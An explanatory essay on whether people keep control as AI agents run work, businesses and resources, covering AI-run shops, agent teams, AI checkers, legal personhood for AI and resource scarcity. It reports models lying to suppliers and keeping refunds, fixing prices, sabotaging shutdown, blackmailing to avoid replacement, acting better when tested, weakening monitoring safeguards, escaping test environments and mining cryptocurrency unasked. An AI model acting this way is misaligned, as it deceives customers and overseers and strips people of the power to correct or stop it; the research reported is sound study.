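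OpenAI's agents run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a human researcher works. This figure measures only running time, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, although Kahn describes it as research output. An agent that spends a night on a useless experiment adds as much to the figure as one that makes a discovery in the same time.

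Outside the AI companies, about a quarter of a sample of individual Codex users had given OpenAI's coding agent at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). An AI model estimated the hours, and the sample excluded anyone who had not let OpenAI train on their requests.

The bottleneck that Catalini and colleagues describe has already appeared at Anthropic, where human code review now limits how fast the company can work, according to The Next Web. This suggests that checking is falling behind, but also that the company still waits for it. The hollow economy would begin when companies stopped waiting for people to check the work.

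### Doing the work and choosing its aims

People can delegate all the work and still decide what it is for. The Decoder describes a future sketched by Anthropic in which people keep this kind of control while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the higher number, each person would direct the equivalent of 1,000 workers, with 2.4 minutes for each in a 40-hour week.

Carrying out an aim involves many smaller choices. A research director might ask for a model that is cheaper to run, and an agent might then choose which 50 experiments to try. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared the next step chosen by the company's best model in research sessions with the one a person had chosen. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. People were still better at judging which problems mattered and when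 to abandon an approach.

AI has made major progress in mathematics without choosing its own aims. Patel cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI has still solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. This is mildly reassuring for human control, since people can gain a great deal from AI while choosing the problems themselves.

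But small choices can add up to an aim that nobody chose. If the director accepts the agent's suggestions every week, and each result determines which project gets money next, after two years the agent may have decided what the laboratory works on. The director would still have control if they could explain why the laboratory had taken that direction and could change it.

### Shops run by AI

Running a business involves many small choices, but people can check the overall result by seeing whether the business makes money. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with suppliers by email and answered customers on the office's messaging system. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

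Anthropic's account of the experiment, *Project Vend*, shows that the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800 in roughly a month. Claude did not take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account it had made up. For a day or so it insisted that it was a person and promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer and red tie.

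In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London with better tools for tracking stock and costs. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared. Much of the improvement came from routine procedures, such as making Claude look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers.

Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, but this worked less well because the chief executive added little protection against mistakes that it was inclined to make itself. Discounts fell by about 80%, but it approved requests for refunds, credit and other lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents also supported a contract to fix the future price of onions until an employee told them that US law had banned such contracts since 1958.

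Journalists tested the system more harshly than Anthropic's staff did. The shop lost hundreds of dollars when The Wall Street Journal tried it in its newsroom in late 2025. Reporters talked the shopkeeper into giving away goods, including a games console, and used forged documents to convince the agents that a board had suspended the AI chief executive.

Andon Labs also runs *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which an AI system starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in February 2026. The companies have since released much stronger models, so the early losses are a poor guide to what AI could earn now.

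For control, how Opus 4.6 made its money matters more than how much it made. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and it lied to suppliers. In a version of the test with several sellers, it also agreed on prices with its competitors. Profit is easy to check but does not show how the agent earned it, so an owner who looked only at the balance would have thought Opus 4.6 the best manager yet.

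### Teams that leave the problem to someone else

Checking one agent also reveals little about how several will behave together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how many lives to give up to save money. Treating 27 of every 100 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 a patient.

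In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, an AI manager divided it among eight AI programmers, all copies of the same model. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in the test, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so neither a model's ability nor its record on one task predicted how its teams would behave.

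Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for the others. Team members were less likely to test the finished program. When they saw that it would miss sick patients, they more often ignored the problem or treated it as someone else's job. Each agent was doing its assigned task, but this obedience did not prevent the harm.

Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. Group chats helped some models a little. The most reliable remedy was to provide a written safety specification and make a single agent responsible for the whole program, with the ability to change any part of it. This is encouraging because a human manager could do the same without checking every line of code.

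All the agents in that experiment shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but drew on the same limited resource. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, it compared these teams with a single agent that served all the users.

In one setting, between four and 16 researchers had jobs to run on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams achieved 30% when their members could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. As teams grew, fewer of their members did anything. Agents built on some other companies' models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between four and seven times per run, though this usually coincided with better results for the group.

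In another setting, a fully booked clinic had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments. When the facts about a patient arrived across several calls, teams of agents running on Opus 5 sometimes missed the deadline. In more than half of those cases, the agent handling the case already had everything it needed, so poor information sharing did not explain all of these failures.

Simple rules made a large difference here too. Paliskara and colleagues told agents to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Opus 5 teams then succeeded in 95% of cases, up from 71%, compared with 84% for the single agent. But each setting needed its own fix, which the researchers found by repeating the same scenarios many times. A real economy of agents would offer fewer chances to repeat the same situation.

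### Trading too fast for anyone to approve

For decades, stock traders have let software make decisions too fast for a person to approve each one. A program can place thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one, so people write its instructions in advance and regulators limit what it can do.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss, largely within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, US market regulators traced the crash to an already nervous market and a large investor's program for selling $4.1 billion of futures (contracts that follow share prices).

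The investor had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold even faster.

The program followed its owner's instructions. A minimum price would have stopped it, but the owner had instead limited its sales to a fixed share of trading volume, so it sold faster as other programs traded more.

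An automatic rule helped to end the fall by halting trading on the futures exchange for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Meanwhile, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too fast, and required brokers to run automatic checks on orders before sending them to an exchange.

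The checks protect only firms that build them properly. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

Markets show that people can govern decisions they could never approve one by one. But markets are easier to govern than much of the economy, because a computer can monitor a price, a short pause does little harm, and exchanges can cancel a trade. Nobody can cancel a dam after the valley has flooded, and if a thousand companies slowly change what they choose to build, there is no clear moment to pause them.

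### Goals, budgets and AI that checks AI

Those who expect people to keep control can accept almost everything Catalini and colleagues say about human hours. Gondauri and Batiashvili use "human sovereignty" to mean that people remain responsible for goals, limits and unusual cases and keep the final power to override, even though they do not perform every task. On this view, the number of decisions a person approves is a poor measure of control.

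A budget is the simplest example of a limit that works even if the owner doesn't understand the agent's reasoning. If a purchasing agent's bank account holds $5,000 and the agent cannot borrow, it can lose at most $5,000 of its owner's money, however clever or fast it is. But the budget doesn't limit the harm to other people. An agent could do far more than $5,000 of damage by ordering the wrong chemical, and a million agents with the same budget could spend $5 billion on the same thing in one morning.

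Limits rule out bad outcomes that people anticipated. Someone still has to judge whether agents are pursuing the right aim within those limits. If people don't have time, the obvious answer is to use other AI systems, which can read every transaction, work as fast as the agents and pass doubtful cases to a person. In the company with 1,000 hours for checking, an AI checker that found the riskiest 5% of jobs would let experts concentrate on those.

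Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the systems may miss the same faults. Two AI checkers might each catch 90% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, about ten faults in 1,000 get past both. If the second checker misses every fault the first one misses, 100 get past, and the owner sees the two checkers agree completely.

People don't have to check all the work to find out whether two checkers miss the same faults. They could plant 200 faults and count how many get past both. If each checker misses 10% of them, about two should get past both when the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, and 20 when they are the same. But the test covers only faults that people know how to make. It also assumes that the checkers treat planted faults like real ones, and a system that recognised the test might not.

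The reply therefore works best where checkers can be simple. A program that blocks payments above a limit, or checks each step of a proof, does not need good judgement, and engineers can inspect it thoroughly. Deciding whether a drug trial was honest, or whether a company still serves its customers, requires a checker almost as capable as the agents it checks, and people would find it as hard to check as the agents themselves.

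Agents must also be unable to tamper with the systems that monitor them. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In November, California sued the company, alleging that its agents had escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents. Owners who rely on AI checkers would need to run them on systems that the agents cannot alter, and keep enough human experts to notice when the checkers stop finding problems.

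## Can AI systems hold property and spend it on their own ends?

A spending limit on an agent works only while the money belongs to someone else. To capture resources for themselves, AI systems would have to possess them, legally or in practice, and be free to spend them without permission. They would also need aims that differ from those of anyone they act for.

An AI system can possess money and spend it freely without having ends of its own. Suppose a dying billionaire leaves $1 billion to a fund run by an AI system, with instructions to buy malaria nets that nobody can change. The system chooses every purchase, but only to carry out the billionaire's wishes. If a vaccine later makes the nets unnecessary, the system may keep buying them, and no living person can redirect the money. People can therefore lose control of resources to a system that does exactly what it was told. Conversely,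 a system whose only aim was to prove theorems could do little to pursue that aim if its owner had to approve every payment.

### Software is property

As of 2026, AI systems are not legal persons, so they cannot own property, make contracts or go to court in their own name. Companies are legal persons, but animals and trees generally are not. The law professor Lynn LoPucki explains in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the law treats software as property. Whatever an AI agent buys therefore belongs to the person or company it acts for.

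Some US states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. Idaho passed the first in 2022, and its law also covers nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of bills in twelve states, counts Tennessee as a fourth state with such a law, but The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June.

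A pending Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). Any assets associated with an AI system would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

A Utah law stops government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). Such a ban alone may not keep assets out of software's control if the software can run a company, which already has legal personhood.

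### A company with no people in it

The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that American law already allows this through the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible kind of company whose owners are called members. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
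3. The founder transfers the program and any equipment it needs to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The company can still own a house or sign a contract, and the program makes its decisions.

Most of the dispute is about the last step. Under a model law that more than twenty states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But according to Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), this is only a default that the operating agreement can change or remove. New York allows 180 days, or another period if the agreement sets one.

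The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and that courts would not accept a result the legislature never intended. Bayern replies that the definition doesn't apply where the context requires otherwise, and that another part of the same law expressly provides for LLCs without members. Bayern's argument about the wording is stronger. But the law gives a company time to replace its last member, and the legislature may not have meant to let it go without one forever. A judge could reasonably decide the case on that basis.

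LoPucki also doubts that a company can stay memberless, but accepts another of Bayern's methods. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company now has a member, so the rules on memberless companies don't apply, yet no person is a member of either.

A company could even have 1,000 human members without being under human control. In another of Bayern's examples, the founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, and the operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder then pays 20 of them to promise to always vote no, so the other 980 can never change anything, even if they all agree.

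Customers could sue these companies, courts could seize their assets, and a state could try to dissolve them. A program that couldn't hire a lawyer could lose every case by default. Investors would have little reason to set up such a company, since they would give up their claim on its profits. But LoPucki suggests that some founders would have other motives, such as terrorism or running a charity after their death.

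LoPucki's larger worry is that governments would struggle to find or regulate these companies. States compete to offer easy terms because they earn money by registering companies, which brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. A company registered in one state can operate in the others while its home state's law governs its internal affairs, so one permissive state might be enough to let these companies operate across the country. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that companies formed in the US are also currently exempt from reporting their owners to the federal government.

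Delaware is considering letting AI agents run companies. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes the proposed Artificial Intelligence Company, which would give an agent a legal entity that could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a trial that regulators supervise. In October 2026 James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

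In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) reports a warning from two researchers that AI-run companies could escape accountability by copying themselves. For example, a company that expected to lose a lawsuit might start a second company, run by a copy of the same software, and move its customers there. The winner of the lawsuit would then have to try to recover the money from the new company.

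### Money without a bank

Banks have to check who their customers are, but anyone who knows the secret key to a Bitcoin wallet can spend what is in it. Software could therefore control money in practice without owning it in law. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) imagined a program that runs vending machines, pays people in Bitcoin to restock them, and uses the proceeds to keep operating.

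The best-known real case of an AI holding money is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the developer Andy Ayrey ran on the social network X. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. After the chatbot promoted a new token called GOAT, its wallet held cryptocurrency worth far more. Ayrey controlled the wallet and the chatbot's access to X, so he could have moved the money or switched the chatbot off. The money was in Truth Terminal's name, but the chatbot did not legally own it and could not spend it without him.

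A program could be free of such a person only if it kept its key secret and paid for its own computing. Even then, the company that rented it a server could switch it off. The program would be much harder to stop if it kept copies with several such companies under false names and none of them knew what they were hosting.

### Giving AI agents something to lose

Arbel and colleagues want to give AI agents a legal identity so that courts can hold them to account. In one of their examples, a family asks an AI agent to speed up the home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. One of the agents connects the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one was responsible.

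Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people own but AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Its owner would give a managing AI system a secret digital key, and an action would count as the company's only if it had a signature that traced back to that key. The manager could give other agents narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with an agent could check its authority in a public register, which investigators could also use to trace the company to its human owners.

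If an agent broke the law, a court could take the A-corp's assets. Arbel and colleagues argue that this would deter AI systems whether or not they feel anything, because nearly every goal requires money and computing power. The manager would also have a reason to supervise other agents closely, since the company would lose resources it needed if they made mistakes.

The threat works only if the company has enough to lose. Suppose an A-corp could make $300,000 from a fraud, with a 20% chance of getting caught and losing everything it had. If it has $1 million, it gains $40,000 on average from the fraud. If it has $2 million, it loses $160,000 on average. But having more assets also makes an AI-run company more powerful.

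The human owner could normally take the profits or close the company. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let the AI systems spend some of the company's money on their own goals, as a kind of salary, if that made them work better. The manager might pay other agents in the same way. People would still legally own the company, but some of its resources could go to ends that no person chose.

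Registration would have to be compulsory, because criminals and careless businesses would prefer anonymous agents. Arbel and colleagues want the law to require agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps, and to require businesses to check their credentials. It would then be harder for a company to escape a court judgment by copying itself, because an unregistered copy would struggle to buy computing power legally. Foreign or criminal suppliers could still sell to the copy.

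### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and Salib propose giving AI systems their own rights to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits. The systems could use these rights even against the wishes of the companies that made them.

Salib and Goldstein's argument starts from a conflict between people and AI systems under present law. If an AI system shares only 40% of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system cannot achieve its own goals if the owner replaces it, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

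Their conclusion is easier to see with some invented scores.

| One side's choice | Its score if the other side stays peaceful | Its score if the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Stay peaceful, with trade | 8 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Without trade, attacking always scores higher, so both sides attack and get 1 point each. If peace brings future trade, staying peaceful towards a peaceful partner scores 8 instead of 4. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. In this example, trade does this only if it is worth more than one point to each side, and that may stop being true if AI systems no longer need anything people can sell.

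Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler solutions. Threatening AI systems with punishment would add little if they already expected people to switch them off. AI systems would find it hard to trust a right not to be switched off, because people could withdraw it later, and the right would benefit AI systems at people's expense. Enforceable contracts give both sides something they want, and each contract is small enough for a court to handle.

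A-corps would create a weaker incentive for peace, because a human owner could still close the company and keep its assets, but they would leave people with more control. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that AI systems should have an inalienable right to own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power they need to exist. That right would make it much harder for people to take back resources from a system they no longer trusted.

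*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that giving AI systems rights need not prevent people from shutting down a dangerous one, if courts balance rights against each other and follow fair procedures, as they do in human rights cases. For instance, a court might order an immediate shutdown and hear the case afterwards. This would protect people only if the court could act before the system moved its money or copied itself.

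The main objection to all these rights is that they would speed up the transfer of wealth away from people. Salib and Goldstein imagine people giving AI systems computing power in return for a cancer cure. Both sides would gain, but the systems could use the computing power to earn more. Each trade that made peace more attractive could also shrink people's share of the economy.

Arbel and colleagues reply that the income from automation has to go somewhere, and might otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share the money out, and voters could ban them from critical industries or limit their size. These are good reasons to prefer registered companies to hidden ones, but they depend on people still controlling the government once the A-corps are rich. LoPucki points out that a company run by software would have the same right as other companies to spend money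 on political campaigns, so it could oppose the taxes.

### Whether models pursue aims that nobody gave them

The strongest reason to expect AI systems to seek resources is that resources are useful for ordinary goals as well as unusual ones. More computing power could help an agent cure a disease or make paperclips. An obedient agent might therefore gather resources to pursue a goal it was given, as Opus 4.6 did when it lied and fixed prices to make its vending machine business more profitable. Researchers would have to rule out this explanation to show that a system has aims of its own.

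In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would protect their own operation. It gave them a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Arbel and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When Palisade explicitly told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

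The experiment does not show that o3 wanted to survive, because stopping the shutdown also helped it finish the problems. Other versions make the result harder to dismiss, because some models resisted more when Palisade told them they were the only copy and would never run again. However, o3 resisted less when told to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself", so small changes in wording mattered a great deal.

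In a more elaborate test, Anthropic gave models control of email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. In a further experiment, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. Good behaviour in an obvious test may therefore be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

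Neither experiment gave models a chance to accumulate wealth. An incident at the Chinese company Alibaba came closer. Researchers training an agent called ROME reported that it had used some of their computer chips to mine cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks called for this. A firewall detected the suspicious traffic, and the researchers could stop the mining because they controlled the servers. This was an unplanned incident, so it provides no estimate of how often agents do this. The agent took computing power for a purpose its principals had not set, but the incident doesn't show that it had a lasting wish for money or any plan for spending it.

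The models in these experiments are also several generations old, and each run was short. A model that sabotages a shutdown in 79% of these runs does not have a 79% chance of seizing resources over a year of ordinary work. An agent that keeps its memories and savings for years might develop more stable aims than a model that starts over with every task. It would also have more time to learn what its owners wanted and more chances to hide its actions.

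A better test would give agents more money than their jobs require, with no instructions about the surplus. One agent might run a warehouse for a year on twice the budget it needs. If it returned the surplus or asked what to do with it, that would be some evidence against hidden aims. If it bought itself more computing power after the warehouse was running well, researchers could tell it that the owner did not want this and see whether it stopped.

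## Who gets the energy, chips and land?

An AI system acquiring more computing power for itself would need chips, a building to put them in, and electricity. So would an obedient system expanding its owner's business. Either could make life harder for people who never deal with it, because they need some of the same things.

An economy can produce plenty of goods and still run short of the energy and land needed to make them. Suppose a household earns $40,000 a year and spends half of it on manufactured goods and half on rent and energy. Automation halves the price of the goods, but demand from data centres and robot factories pushes up the price of rent and energy. The household can still afford everything it bought before if rent and energy rise by no more than 50%. If they triple, the same purchases cost $70,000, while landlords gain from the higher rents.

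How long such a squeeze lasts depends on supply. If only one megawatt-hour of electricity is available, and a bakery can earn $200 from it while a data centre can earn $500, the data centre will outbid the bakery. Normally a power company responds by generating more, and the price falls back towards the cost of generation. Land is different because people can rarely make more of it.

### What data centres use, and who pays for it

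Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of world demand, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Their use grew by 17% that year, and use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach around 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, which would be about 3% of world demand and slightly more than Japan uses today. It also projects that data centres will cause nearly half of the increase in US electricity use over that period.

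Spending has grown faster than electricity use. Capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026. That would bring it to about $700 billion, equal to 2.4% of US GDP in 2024, although some of it goes abroad or to things other than AI. For comparison, Trammell and Korinek put US spending on all information-processing equipment at under 2% of GDP in 2024.

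Executives decide on these projects, but they increasingly need outside funding. The IEA finds that data centres have become too expensive for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of building now depends on what investors and lenders expect to earn.

Projects also need planning permission and usually a grid connection. Developers have proposed 140 data centres in the UK that could together need 50 gigawatts, according to *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. That is 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. Officials and grid operators will have to turn down or delay many of these projects unless the developers withdraw them first.

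Data centres can raise or lower the price of electricity for everyone else. Suppose a region's power lines cost $100 million a year and carry a million megawatt-hours, so customers pay $100 per megawatt-hour for the lines. If a data centre uses another 250,000 megawatt-hours on the existing lines, the charge falls to $80. If it needs new lines that cost an extra $50 million a year, and regulators spread that cost over all customers, the charge rises to $120. Regulators could instead bill the data centre for the new lines.

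### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory chips are the clearest case so far of AI taking an input away from other buyers. Phones, laptops and AI servers all need them, and the factories that make them cannot expand quickly. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

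IDC's December 2026 forecast shows how this affects phones and computers. Some of the figures below are calculated from IDC's growth rates, and the number of cheap phones in 2026 comes from an earlier forecast.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
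| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Higher memory prices hurt poorer buyers most. If they add $40 to the cost of every phone, a $150 phone becomes 27% more expensive and a $1,000 phone only 4%. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8% in 2027 and shipments of Android phones, which include most of the cheap ones, to fall by 15.8%. Phone makers' total revenue rises slightly, even though they sell far fewer phones.

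New memory factories should eventually help, but IDC expects AI and servers to get the new capacity first and other buyers to get relief only in the second half of 2028. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that PC sales may not rebound even if demand for AI cools. The forecasts are uncertain. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) predicted a larger fall in shipments for 2026 than IDC does now, but IDC has since cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones.

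Firms run by people made all these choices. Technology companies ordered the data centres, memory makers sold them chips, and phone makers raised their prices. Any of them could have decided otherwise, and governments could still reserve some memory for consumer goods, as they have rationed materials in wartime. Many people who now pay more for a phone also use the AI services the data centres provide. The shortage shows that demand for AI can divert an input from other uses on a large scale while people remain in control.

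### When machines use more than they add

The economist Anton Korinek has tried to model an economy in which machines, like people, use resources for themselves. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), both supply work and use part of what the economy produces to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, he compares the electricity machines use to the food people eat. The machines don't need to be conscious for this to hold.

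In the model, output is

Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

where Lʰ and Lᵐ are human and machine labour, Aʰ and Aᵐ are their productivity, and T is something nobody can make more of, such as land or a limited supply of energy. Everything produced goes either to people or to machines, so Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y.

Machines compete with people if each one takes more than it contributes. If they are productive enough, they can support more people than the economy could without them. But when land is fixed, each extra machine adds less than the last. In the following invented example, each machine uses up one unit of output a year.

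| Machines | Total output | Used by machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 130 | 10 | 120 |
| 30 | 160 | 30 | 130 |
| 60 | 175 | 60 | 115 |
| 100 | 185 | 100 | 85 |

Total output rises in every row, but people are best off with 30 machines. The next 30 machines add 15 units of output but use up 30 units, so an owner who had to pay for their upkeep would switch them off. Machines with their own income, perhaps from land or shares, could use it to cover the shortfall and keep running.

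In Korinek's model, machines could gain command of resources through the market, by starting out with assets, producing more or saving more patiently than people do, or outside it, by outwitting people or using force. Korinek concludes that an economy run entirely by and for machines is possible, and warns that competition for scarce resources could push most people below subsistence. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) places this danger in a second stage of automation, after a first in which people work less but still account for most consumption.

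Korinek's evidence that artificial agents already absorb resources for themselves is weaker than the model. It includes expensive land in Silicon Valley, labour's falling share of income and technology companies' spending on server farms. Korinek treats Google and Facebook as early examples of artificial agents. But both companies have human executives and shareholders, so their spending shows that machines absorb resources, but not that they do so on their own behalf.

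Living standards can fall while output rises only if three conditions hold. AI's demand for something people need must grow faster than the supply, AI systems or their owners must be able to outbid most people for it, and people's combined income from wages, rents, dividends and benefits must fail to keep up with the higher price. If any condition fails, people can keep buying what they bought before. If all three hold for long enough, the result could be absolute disempowerment.

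### What happened to horses

Horses ploughed fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) notes that the economist Wassily Leontief expected much the same to happen to human workers.

A working horse eats hay from land that could grow something else. Once a tractor can do the ploughing for less than the hay is worth, the farmer has a reason to sell the horse and plant wheat. Epoch AI argues that keeping an AGI running would probably cost less than keeping a person alive. People who had nothing to sell but their work would then earn too little to live on, just as the horse's ploughing is no longer worth its hay.

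Unlike horses, however, people own land and can vote and sue. Even horses did not disappear, but their owners decide how many to breed and where they live. The history of horses gives some hope that people could live comfortably once their work was no longer needed, but no reason to expect that they would stay in control.

### Robots that build more robots

Land and energy could become scarce much sooner if the number of machines could grow without more workers. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast this could happen using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys ore, electricity and machinery.

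Binder replaces the workers in every industry with robots and computer chips, which other industries in the table can produce. Binder then calculates the mix of industries in which each year's output replaces what has worn out and enlarges every industry by the same proportion. If such an economy reinvested everything, it would double in about a year, or in well under two years counting construction time. If it reinvested only half and gave the rest to people, it would double every 20 months. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be no one to staff extra factories.

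The profits would be enormous at first. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, assumes a $100,000 robot and still finds that it would pay for itself in less than six months. With outside investment, the number of robots could grow faster than the robots' own earnings would allow, until factories reached the limit of how quickly they could build them.

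People might notice higher prices before abundance, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, much as data-centre operators have outbid phone makers for memory. In Binder's simulations, the economy takes several years to double for the first time, while electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. By contrast, the IEA expects the extra growth from AI to raise world energy demand by only 1–4% by 2035, because it assumes that AI makes today's economy more productive rather than replacing all its workers.

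Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Even if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again, provided the workers freed from the other tasks could learn the remaining one.

Binder's calculation is good evidence that materials and machinery would not by themselves hold growth to today's pace. It is much weaker evidence about when faster growth could start, because it assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work and run robots well enough to do all physical work. In August 2026, Binder thought AI systems were not close to that.

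### More supply, landowners and permits

Trammell and Korinek don't expect a shortage of natural resources to stop growth soon. Less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, and that share is not noticeably rising. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals are widespread in the Earth's crust, although mining them at low concentrations takes energy.

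In one of their models, land and other fixed resources always receive 5% of income. If technology improves by 1% a year, full automation raises long-run growth from about 1.5% a year to 20%. But if machines cannot easily replace land, its share of income rises towards 100% as the number of machines grows.

That would greatly benefit landowners. AI companies would have to pay more for land as it became scarcer, so people as a whole could grow richer even as the shortage ruined those without land. Landowners could also refuse to sell. A farmer who instead leases a field to a data centre for 20 years can take it back afterwards. But each owner may find the offer too good to turn down, like the aristocrats who profited from railways on their estates, even if landowners as a group would do better to hold out.

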